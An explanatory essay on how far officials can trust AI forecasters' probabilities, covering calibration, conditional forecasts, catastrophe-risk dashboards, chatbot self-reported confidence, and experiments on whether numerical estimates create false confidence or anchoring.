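AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held each season. One came third in spring 2026, and by September an AI had won for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. He nevertheless judged language models to be close to the best human forecasters in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a year after writing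 that they could not compete.

So on questions that resolve within a few months, a 37% from one of the best AI forecasters deserves about as much trust as a 37% from a very good human. But *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated forecaster can still earn a good Brier score if it separates likely events from unlikely ones, even while being overconfident about both. Suppose a system gives only two answers, 95% and 5%, and the events happen 85% and 15% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10² = 0.1375, better than the average in the Good Judgment Project. Yet the events it puts at 5% happen three times as often as forecast, so an official who weighs those risks against the cost of preventing them will prepare too little. Before relying on exact figures, she would want to see how often events the system put at 5% or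 37% have happened.

### "If we impose sanctions"

Officials usually want to know more than the chance that something will happen. De Neufville argues that decision-makers find the probability of one outcome hard to use on its own, because they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that. The official in the foreign ministry might ask how likely the ceasefire is to collapse if her government imposes sanctions, and how likely if it does not.

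AI forecasters have a weaker record on such conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters. The Institute was preparing a new test. Companies already offer conditional forecasts, so the official can get two exact percentages with little evidence of their accuracy.

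Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead a policymaker about the effect of sanctions, because governments tend to impose them when a ceasefire is already in trouble. Suppose that 40 out of 100 ceasefires are shaky and 60 are firm.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Shaky ceasefires | 15 of 30 collapse (50%) | 6 of 10 collapse (60%) |
| Firm ceasefires | 1 of 10 collapses (10%) | 10 of 50 collapse (20%) |
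| All ceasefires | 16 of 40 collapse (40%) | 16 of 60 collapse (27%) |

Sanctions cut the risk of collapse by ten percentage points for both kinds of ceasefire. But a well-calibrated forecast based only on whether a government had imposed sanctions would put the chance of collapse at 40% with them and 27% without. An official who read these figures as the effect of her decision would wrongly conclude that sanctions raise the risk.

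One remedy is to have the AI forecast many combinations of circumstances, such as the state of the ceasefire, the season and the strength of each army, and compare cases that differ only in the sanctions. Making that many forecasts would exhaust a human team, but an AI system needs only some extra computing. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. Testing it is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. The Institute is therefore trying the idea in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch the result.

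### Rare catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard that shows the median of four leading models' forecasts of disasters. In September, the median forecast was a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population within 12 months, a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050.

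The second decimal place in 0.47% is hard to defend. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A government that based its spending on expected losses could justify spending five times as much under the highest forecast as under the lowest. Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 2%. The Institute cites AI's results on ForecastBench as a reason to take the forecasts seriously, but ForecastBench's questions resolve much sooner and concern more ordinary events.

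The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of such numbers in public policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* deals with human forecasts of extinction, though most of the argument also applies to forecasts by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from physics and thousands of small impacts. Nobody has comparable cases or a tested theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes the people burdened by its policies an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

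Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could not make up for the missing explanation. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly, while the second never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would come out ahead on the Brier score, because the penalty for errors near zero is tiny.

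The figure of a trillion forecasts depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, much of the noise would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. A direct check of calibration needs even fewer. If events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, at least one of 300 unrelated events should occur about 95% of the time. If none occurs, that suggests the forecaster's 1% is too high. Officials could check an AI advisor this way on coups or bank failures, but not on human extinction, which has no comparable events to count. No scoring method can fix that lack of comparable events, so it is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

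Alexander also notes that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. Some experts doubt that forecasters are worse at this subject than at others. But AIRO's figures depend on how fast AI advances. When the models assumed progress at the upper end of their expectations, the probability they gave a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

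An official who sets a budget for preventing catastrophes must form some view of the odds. She could reasonably conclude from AIRO that they are probably between 1 and 10% by 2050, though the evidence is weak. The figure of 6% adds little to that range.

### When the same system gives different answers

On ordinary questions too, an AI advisor's number partly reflects chance. In Murphy's "Gulf of America" example, the forecasts from five runs of one program had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averages of five such runs would still have a standard deviation of about nine points (20 divided by the square root of 5). An error of that size adds about 0.008 to the expected Brier score, ten times what rounding to the nearest ten points adds on average. If the ceasefire forecast were equally unstable, the official could easily have received 30% or 45% instead of 37%. Many questions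 will produce less variation, but she cannot tell from a single number whether hers is one of them.

The choice of model and instructions also affects the forecast. Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same instructions but different models or research tools. In the spring, a bot using GPT-5.1 with extra reasoning scored 11.3 points per question relative to the field, while the same model on its standard setting scored 4.6. The instructions told every bot that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which would tend to lower the forecast for a ceasefire's collapse. Metaculus says the wording of instructions matters less with stronger models.

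New evidence may also move an AI forecast too little. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models' revisions were usually too cautious and also inconsistent. If peace talks break down and the official asks again, a small change from 37% to 41% may have more to do with how the model revises its forecasts than with the talks.

Some agents state a probability that their own analysis contradicts. The forecasting company FutureSearch described several cases in May 2026, in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*. One benchmark question asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast, as if it were still October 2025, whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in that year's New York mayoral election. The primary had drawn 1.1 million voters, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, so the agent estimated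 turnout at 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than two million people voted.

The projection was only 3% above the threshold, so a forecast just over 50% would have been reasonable. To justify 25%, the agent needed a reason to expect the ratio to fall. Instability was not enough, because an unstable ratio can just as easily rise. In another case, the agent identified how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, but gave it an 8% chance. The Council adopted one that way in November.

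These examples come from an audit of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Some events with an 8% chance are also bound to occur. The audit found errors in the other direction too, such as an 85% forecast of a sharp fall in the Argentine peso that did not happen. FutureSearch observes that the analysis is sometimes better than the conclusion. This is a problem for busy readers, who will look only at the conclusion. In the New York case, an official who received only the number would have missed the reasoning, which was more useful.

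### Asking a chatbot how sure it is

The developer of a purpose-built forecaster can test it on hundreds of resolved questions, but an official may instead put her question to an ordinary chatbot. Using a chatbot is less of a handicap than it used to be. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialized systems. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best simple bot, which did a search and ran the same prompt five times, came 18th out of 173.

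She should be more wary of the question people tend to ask next, which is how sure the chatbot is of its answer. A chatbot will readily reply "90%", but two studies from 2026 suggest that such figures are a poor measure of the chatbot's own reliability.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer exam-style questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Four models answered without step-by-step reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, these models' numerical ratings identified the right one only 51 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings were usually much better at predicting whether the model would give its answer to the user. On one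 test, Gemma 4 gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence rating of 100.

The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models: a preview of Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. In the models without reasoning, the internal probabilities for each possible answer were a better guide. They ranked the right answer higher 62 to 80% of the time, but a chatbot's users normally cannot see them.

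The second study, *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), compared numbers with words. It tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on short puzzles about objects hidden in boxes, including 300 whose clues left the answer open. When the model could express doubt with words like "might", it wrongly sounded certain in 14% of these 300 cases. When it could answer "I don't know", it failed to do so in 27%. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80%.

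Neither study tested forecasts of world events or the strongest models of late 2026, and the second study cites evidence that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence. Even so, a chatbot's "90% sure" is a poor substitute for the statement of analytic confidence an intelligence analyst would attach to an estimate. An official would learn more by asking the question several times in fresh conversations, comparing the answers, and checking the sources for each.

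## Whether numbers create false confidence

On questions that resolve within a few months, an exact percentage from one of the best AI forecasters deserves about as much trust as one from a very good human forecaster. According to the illusions-of-rigor thesis, officials will trust the AI's percentage more than it deserves simply because it is a number.

The thesis that numbers create false confidence combines several claims: that a number makes the evidence seem stronger than a word does, that decision-makers accept this impression, and that they then act more readily, give the estimate more weight, or stop looking for further information. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, an official could think that "37%" sounds more scientific than "unlikely" and still do exactly what she would have done anyway.

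### Precision as a sign of knowledge

In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on what people infer from precise figures, both described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, such as "20.85 miles" or "21 miles", and judged the people with more precise answers to be more confident. The second copied the television game *The Price Is Right*. Players guessed prices with the help of audience suggestions, such as $60 or $63. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and they preferred those who had given precise figures.

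Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain such results by the ordinary rules of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker is only as precise as her knowledge allows, so they rely more on precise statements. In their earlier experiments, the effect disappeared when listeners had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, honesty or willingness to cooperate. An official who already distrusts an AI advisor would therefore gain no confidence from a precise estimate such as 37%.

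When the estimate comes from a person, precision is often a sound reason to trust it more. A colleague who says "37%" when she could have said "about 40%" has probably thought about the difference. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analyzed people's estimates under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. Precision also revealed something about the estimators' confidence that their explicit ratings did not.

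A typical AI forecaster reports the average of its runs to the nearest percentage point, whether the runs agreed closely or differed by 40 points. The precision of a figure like 37% therefore comes from the arithmetic. An official who takes it as a sign of knowledge, as she would if a colleague said 37%, will overestimate how well supported the forecast is.

It is less clear that officials read probabilities this way. The geography and price experiments used quantities, and someone who states an exact distance implies near certainty about it, but an adviser who gives a 37% chance of collapse is acknowledging that the ceasefire could go either way. Neither experiment shows that people consider 37% better founded than 35%, or than "unlikely".

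### Do people want advisors to sound certain?

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested whether people dislike uncertainty in advice, which would give forecasters a strong reason to hide it behind exact figures. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events and then rated it or chose between two advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they tended to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, which is that people didn't like it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably".

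These results suggest that an AI advisor can admit doubt about an event without losing its audience's trust, as long as it states the doubt plainly. They also show how a percentage could mislead. "There is a 37% chance of collapse" conveys that collapse is uncertain, but it sounds confident, and an official cannot tell from it whether the forecaster has good grounds for choosing 37%.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports a later series of studies that measured whether people followed the advice. The 17,615 participants made predictions, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a forecast, which in most of the studies came from a statistical model. Some saw only the forecast's best guess, for example 45 points. Others also saw an estimated 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants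 chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and they earned more for more accurate submissions.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval may help people see that their own guess is unreasonable when it falls outside the interval. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so a range could also increase people's reliance on a bad model, creating false confidence without false precision.

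Numbers may also make a forecaster more credible than words do. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 North Americans imagined consulting a financial advisor about a stock. The advisor gave either a low chance of a large rise ("unlikely" or "about a 20% chance") or a high one ("likely" or "about a 70% chance"). Participants then learned what happened and rated the advisor.

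For high probabilities, whether the advisor had used words or numbers made no difference to their credibility. For low ones, the advisor who had said "20%" kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose after all, but less if it fell. Collins and Mandel think this is because "unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, which can prove right or wrong, while "20%" is less clearly a recommendation.

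An official has to judge a forecast before she knows the outcome. In earlier experiments, which Collins and Mandel set out to replicate, Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference in credibility between words and numbers at that stage. They also found that after a low-probability event occurred, a range of 10 to 30% protected the forecaster's credibility as well as an exact 20% did. So numbers don't reliably raise credibility, and when they do, precision is not the main reason.

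### The test on national security officials

Friedman and colleagues knew of no direct test of the thesis in national security when they ran their experiments in August 2015. They turned it into three predictions, that numerical probabilities would:

- increase support for a proposed operation
- amplify opinions, so that good prospects look better and bad prospects look worse
- make people less willing to wait for more information

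The participants included 407 officials from the National War College and Air University, which train American officers for senior posts. About 62% were active-duty US officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. The rest were foreign officers or civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Of the officials invited, more than 95% took part. Another 3,017 people answered online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

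The first experiment used three fictional decisions: whether to raid a compound to free hostages, launch a drone strike, or help local forces fight an insurgency. In the hostage story, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers, and intelligence had traced them to a compound in Manbij, Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, while others read that there was a 65% chance. The story gave four more probabilities in the same format, including the chances that the rescue would succeed and that civilians would be harmed. Each decision had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. For example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was 80%, 65% or 50%, or the equivalent in words.

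Participants rated their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7. Both 208 officials at the National War College and 1,458 people online considered all three decisions. The table shows how much average support changed when numbers replaced words.

| Participants | Pessimistic versions | Neutral versions | Optimistic versions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
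| National War College officials | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Online respondents | −0.39 | −0.75 | −0.16 | −0.45 |

Numbers did not increase support for action in either group. They lowered it by 0.45 points in the online group, a fall that would be very unlikely by chance. The fall of 0.10 among the officials was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.2, so the data are compatible with a small rise in support but not a large one.

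The prediction about amplified opinions also failed. If numbers led people to give the analysts' judgments more weight, support should have risen in the optimistic versions and fallen most in the pessimistic ones. It did not rise in the optimistic versions, and it fell most in the neutral ones.

The 199 officials at Air University read only the neutral hostage story. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with verbal probabilities and 4.52 with numeric ones, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other groups were also more willing to wait when they had numbers, which is the opposite of what the false-confidence thesis predicts. The Air University effect looks large partly because the researchers used the neutral hostage story, which also produced the largest drops in support in the other two groups, 0.92 points at the National War College and 0.98 online.

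Friedman and colleagues conclude that their results "roundly contradict" the illusions-of-rigor argument. This is fair for the claim that numbers make officials rush into risky operations. The experiment is much weaker evidence about why people became more cautious and whether they trusted the estimates more.

### Did the numbers mean the same as the words?

The researchers replaced each phrase with a percentage near the middle of its official range. As earlier studies would suggest, these percentages did not always match what readers take the phrases to mean. The table compares the percentages in the neutral hostage story with typical readings from a 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues used elsewhere in their analysis.

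| Event | Phrase | Number in the story | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the rescue succeeds | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers are killed or wounded | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are killed or wounded | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| The hostages die if the raid fails | Almost certain | 95% | 86% |

Someone who read the phrases in the usual way would have estimated a 59% chance (0.69 × 0.85) of freeing the hostages and a 16% chance of harming civilians. Someone who read the numbers would have estimated 52% (0.65 × 0.80) and 35%. The second reader was considering a riskier raid and had good reason to be more cautious, even if numbers have no psychological effect.

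This problem could also have hidden an illusion of rigor. If numbers made people bolder but these particular numbers described greater dangers, the two effects would have worked against each other. However, people who read the phrases also saw a scale ranking all seven from "remote" to "almost certainly", which may have moved their reading of "unlikely" closer to 35%.

Medical research shows a similar problem in the opposite direction. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten randomized trials, found that patients and other consumers thought side effects were more probable when a leaflet described them in words than when it gave numbers, so numbers would tend to reassure people. In both cases, the apparent effect of format may come from a poor translation between words and numbers.

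The experiment is still a realistic test for an agency deciding whether to replace its phrases with percentages, because the agency would have to convert them in much the same way. But it cannot show how officials would react to a number and a phrase that meant the same thing to them.

Some other features of the experiment limit what it shows about AI advisors:

- All the probabilities were multiples of five. Nobody saw a figure like 37%, so the experiment compared numbers with words and did not test fine precision.
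- The estimates came from human analysts, and officials may react differently to a machine.
- In both formats, the story stressed that the analysts' judgments were "subjective" and based on "incomplete information". An AI advisor's number may reach an official without any such warning.
- Participants answered alone, with nothing at stake and no staff to question the estimate.

The experiment also measured support for action and for waiting, which false confidence could affect, but it did not measure false confidence itself. An official could oppose the raid precisely because she has great confidence in the estimated 35% chance of harming civilians. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 survey, most of the readers who replied felt that percentages increased their confidence in the agency's judgments. That could be true even if percentages also made them more careful. Friedman and colleagues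 came closest to measuring false confidence when they asked participants how confident they were in making their decisions. Those who had numbers were slightly more confident, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Officials can also become falsely confident without seeing any numbers. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration presented the case that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons as if the evidence were reliable, when the case depended on circumstantial evidence and his past behavior. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, who thought the analysts' biggest mistake was that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were in their judgments", rather than that they reached the wrong conclusion.

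### When only one consideration has a number

Friedman and colleagues' experiment could not detect one way that numbers can influence a decision, because they used the same format for all the probabilities in each story. Officials often get a mixture of numbers and words. An official may read in a memo that the ceasefire has a 37% chance of collapse and that withdrawing her staff would cause "considerable" damage to relations with the host government.

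In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) studied mixtures of numbers and words in 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. In one, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay with the company (90% against 70%). The researchers varied which probabilities they gave as numbers and which as words. They told participants exactly what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" was 95%.

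| Format of the probabilities | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Only advancement in numbers | 44.2% |
| Only staying in numbers | 21.8% |

When both probabilities had the same format, people made similar choices, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). This supports the suspicion that mismatched meanings caused much of the caution in the hostage story, although promoting an engineer is a very different decision from ordering a raid. When only one probability was a number, people gave it more weight, an effect Chang and colleagues call "quantification fixation".

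The effect resembles what the illusions-of-rigor thesis describes but has a different cause. People gave numbers more weight because numbers are easier to compare than words or pictures, which makes the differences between them stand out. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the numbers harder to compare, using scores like 23 out of 92 and 51 out of 68 instead of 25 and 75 out of 100. Precision was not the cause, since the effect persisted in a choice between restaurants when the price was a range of $25 to $45 instead of an exact $35. Quantifying a feature also didn't lead people to call it more important.

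People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, but mathematical skill made no detectable difference. An official who is comfortable with numbers may therefore be more at risk than a colleague who dislikes them.

The main experiments did not involve officials or AI forecasts, but AI advisors seem likely to make such mixtures more common. They can easily produce a percentage for any question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, such as whether a ceasefire will collapse within 90 days. Damage to an alliance or to a government's reputation is much harder to express this way. If the restaurant result carries over, giving the forecast as "30 to 45%" would not remove the imbalance. Writing "unlikely" might, but the official would lose useful information. She could instead ask for rough numbers on the other considerations, or at least check whether her decision would change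 if the forecast were also in words.

### Numbers and officials' own estimates

Numbers may also affect officials' own estimates, before or after they consult an AI advisor. In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 35 questions with checkable answers. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. The National War College officials and 1,561 online respondents answered either with percentages or with seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".

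To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven categories as the phrases and gave every answer in a category the same value. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Online, the gap was 11%. When the researchers scored the phrases by their usual meanings instead, the gaps shrank to 6% and 4% but remained significant.

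Officials' percentages were less accurate than their phrases because they expressed too much certainty. The percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases. Once the researchers accounted for the effect of this extra certainty on accuracy, the gap disappeared. Most of the problem came from people who were bad at the task anyway. Among those with above-median scores, the format made no significant difference.

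Friedman and colleagues suggest that someone who is nearly sure of an answer may start from 100% and come down only to 90 or 95%. If she has to choose a phrase instead of a number, she may settle for "very likely", which the official scale applies to chances as low as 80%. But they acknowledge that the result could be an artifact of the answer scales, since people may avoid the phrases at the two ends.

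Friedman's later surveys of national security officials, which probably include the 2015 National War College group, suggest that the choice between words and numbers matters much less than officials' overconfidence. According to his notes, 50,408 of the 63,130 judgments were percentages and 13,480 were phrases (the two figures add up to slightly more than the total). Claims that officials put at 95% were true 62% of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Friedman concludes that the choice made no meaningful difference to his main findings. The two studies are compatible if numbers make this already large overconfidence somewhat worse.

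The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a better score of 0.250, and 68% of them did worse than that. They had some real knowledge, since the statements they considered more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

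The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%. An official who says there is a 60% chance that a ceasefire will collapse might therefore have given more than 40% if asked for the chance that it would hold. Part of her disagreement with an AI advisor may come from the wording of the question.

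### Two minutes of training

Some of this overconfidence is easy to reduce. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short explanation before a survey. They read that earlier participants had been badly overconfident, saw a chart of the results, and learned that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the explanation.

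The officials' answers were also closer to 50%, averaging 23 points away instead of 28. This lower confidence, rather than better knowledge, accounts for about 91% of the improvement. Their average score was still worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by always answering 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (Olson, 2025) reports that the participating institutions have since made the training part of their core curricula.

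### Judging the AI's number

An official who doesn't consult an AI advisor has to rely on human judgment, which is probably overconfident.

Suppose a colleague of hers is 90% sure that the ceasefire will collapse. If he is like the officials in Friedman's surveys, claims he puts at 90% are true only about 58% of the time. He reads the AI advisor's forecast of 37% and moves 39% of the way towards it, the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, which takes him to 69%. He has given the advice a normal amount of weight and is still surer than his own judgment warranted before he received it. (His considered view on a question he knows well may be better than the quick answers in the surveys.)

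In this case the AI's number makes him less overconfident, even if he overrates the evidence behind it. Forecasts near 50% will usually have this effect on people who are too certain. A forecast of 3% or 97% is more dangerous because it can make an overconfident official even more certain, and the training did not test whether she would resist it.

Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes they consider likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and unlikely ones as closer to 40% than 10%, and to apply the same correction to other people's advice. This is sensible for colleagues who have never had feedback on their estimates, and probably for a chatbot that nobody has tested. But it would be a mistake with an AI forecaster with a proven record of good calibration. If such a system puts the chance of a coup at 10%, its expected Brier score is 0.09. An official who adjusts the figure to 40% doubles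 that to 0.18, and she may evacuate an embassy for a risk only a quarter as large as she thinks.

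## Anchoring on a precise forecast

Anchoring occurs when a number shifts a person's estimate further than the information behind that number justifies. If an official starts at 60% and moves towards an AI advisor's forecast of 37%, a researcher can't tell whether the official anchored without knowing how far a reasonable person would move.

### How far a reasonable person would move

Suppose the official trusts the AI advisor exactly as much as herself, and both have seen much the same evidence. She could average the two probabilities, (60 + 37) / 2 = 48.5%. Or she could average the logarithms of the odds, as some AI forecasters do with their own estimates. Her odds of 1.5 and the advisor's odds of 0.587 then combine to 0.94, or a probability of 48.4%. With either method, she moves about halfway to the advisor's figure without any bias.

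Averaging makes less sense if the two estimates draw on different evidence. Suppose she and the AI advisor both started from a base rate of 30%, then she talked to the commanders while the advisor read the news. The base rate gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. Her evidence multiplied these odds by 3.5, and the advisor's multiplied them by 1.37. If the two sets of evidence are independent, together they give odds of 0.429 × 3.5 × 1.37 = 2.06, or a 67% chance of collapse. The advisor's 37% is lower than her estimate, but she should still raise hers, because 37% is above the base rate and so reflects additional evidence for a collapse.

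Most real cases fall between these two, because officials and AI advisors share some sources but not others. A final estimate of 48% could therefore be right, too low or, if the advisor has a much better record than she does, too high.

### What would count as anchoring

Anchoring is clearest when a number changes people's estimates even though everyone believes it is arbitrary. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

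A gap of 55 points on the wheel produced a gap of 20 points in the estimates, or 0.36 points for each point on the wheel. This is close to the average weight people give to real advice, which is 0.39 according to Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. So researchers cannot tell from the size of a shift whether people are learning from a number or anchoring on it. To run a similar test with an AI advisor, researchers could show officials a forecast, tell them that a software fault had generated it at random, and see whether it still affected their estimates.

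The order of information offers another test. If two officials read the same forecast and the same intelligence file, they should reach the same estimate whichever they read first. If those who start with the forecast consistently end up closer to it, its position has given it extra influence. (This is one reason to ask officials for their own estimate before showing them the AI's.)

To test the effect of precision, researchers could give some officials a forecast of "37.4%" and others "35 to 40%", which has a midpoint of 37.5%. They would have to tell both groups how the advisor produced its forecast, because officials might otherwise reasonably take the extra digit as a sign of better evidence. If the first group's estimates still ended up closer to 37.4%, the format would be the likely cause.

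Some studies that report anchoring on AI advice include no such test. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Jason Collins (2025) criticizes a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this claim. In the main part of the first experiment, they reversed some of the model's predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Workers were more likely to follow the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds to answer than when they had 25, and the researchers interpreted this as anchoring bias.

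Collins objects that the workers had good reason to believe the model. In a second experiment, people who saw the AI's predictions did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong but much better when it was right, as one would expect of anyone using an imperfect source. He thinks people more often give AI too little weight than too much. His criticism of the experiments is fair, but it does not rule out anchoring, since people can still give too much weight to a useful forecast.

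### Why exact prices pull harder

Good evidence shows that precise numbers make stronger anchors, although most of it concerns prices. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise number than from a rounded one. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that people move away from an anchor in a series of mental steps, and that the steps are smaller when the number is precise because it brings to mind a finer scale. An official who starts from 37% might move in steps of 1 point and reach 40% after three steps, while one who starts from "about 40%" might move in steps of 5 points and reach 55%.

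FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a 2023 replication of one of the five studies supported the main claim. All 49 studies of the question published by March 2016 had found that more precise anchors had a stronger effect. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *The too-much precision effect* that nearly all of these studies had tested amateurs.

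Loschelder and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,320 people, including professional negotiators. In the first, 223 real-estate agents and 230 amateurs read a house listing and stated the most they would pay. The asking price ranged from a round €980,000 to figures with up to eight significant digits, such as €978,781.63. Each extra digit raised the most that amateurs would pay by about €30,000. Among agents, the curve fitted to their answers rises from about €641,000 for the round price to a peak of about €724,000 at around five digits (for example €978,790). It then falls to about €616,000 at eight digits.

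Another experiment compared car mechanics with car salespeople, who knew roughly as much about cars but had far more negotiating experience. The table shows the average maximum price each group would pay for a used Peugeot.

| Seller's opening price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
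| The same exact prices, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

A very exact price put the salespeople off and made the seller seem less competent to them, unless the seller explained it, for example by mentioning an expert's appraisal and a correction for a small scratch. In both groups, these judgments of competence statistically explained the effect of precision, but the precision of people's counteroffers, which the researchers used as a sign of a finer mental scale, did not.

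These results count against the explanation that people adjust in small steps, though the number of digits in a counteroffer is a crude measure of how someone thinks. A more basic problem is that *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, found no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction at all. People may instead stop adjusting early because a large correction feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* supports this explanation with seven studies and 5,279 participants. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the limit was 6 than when it was 15.

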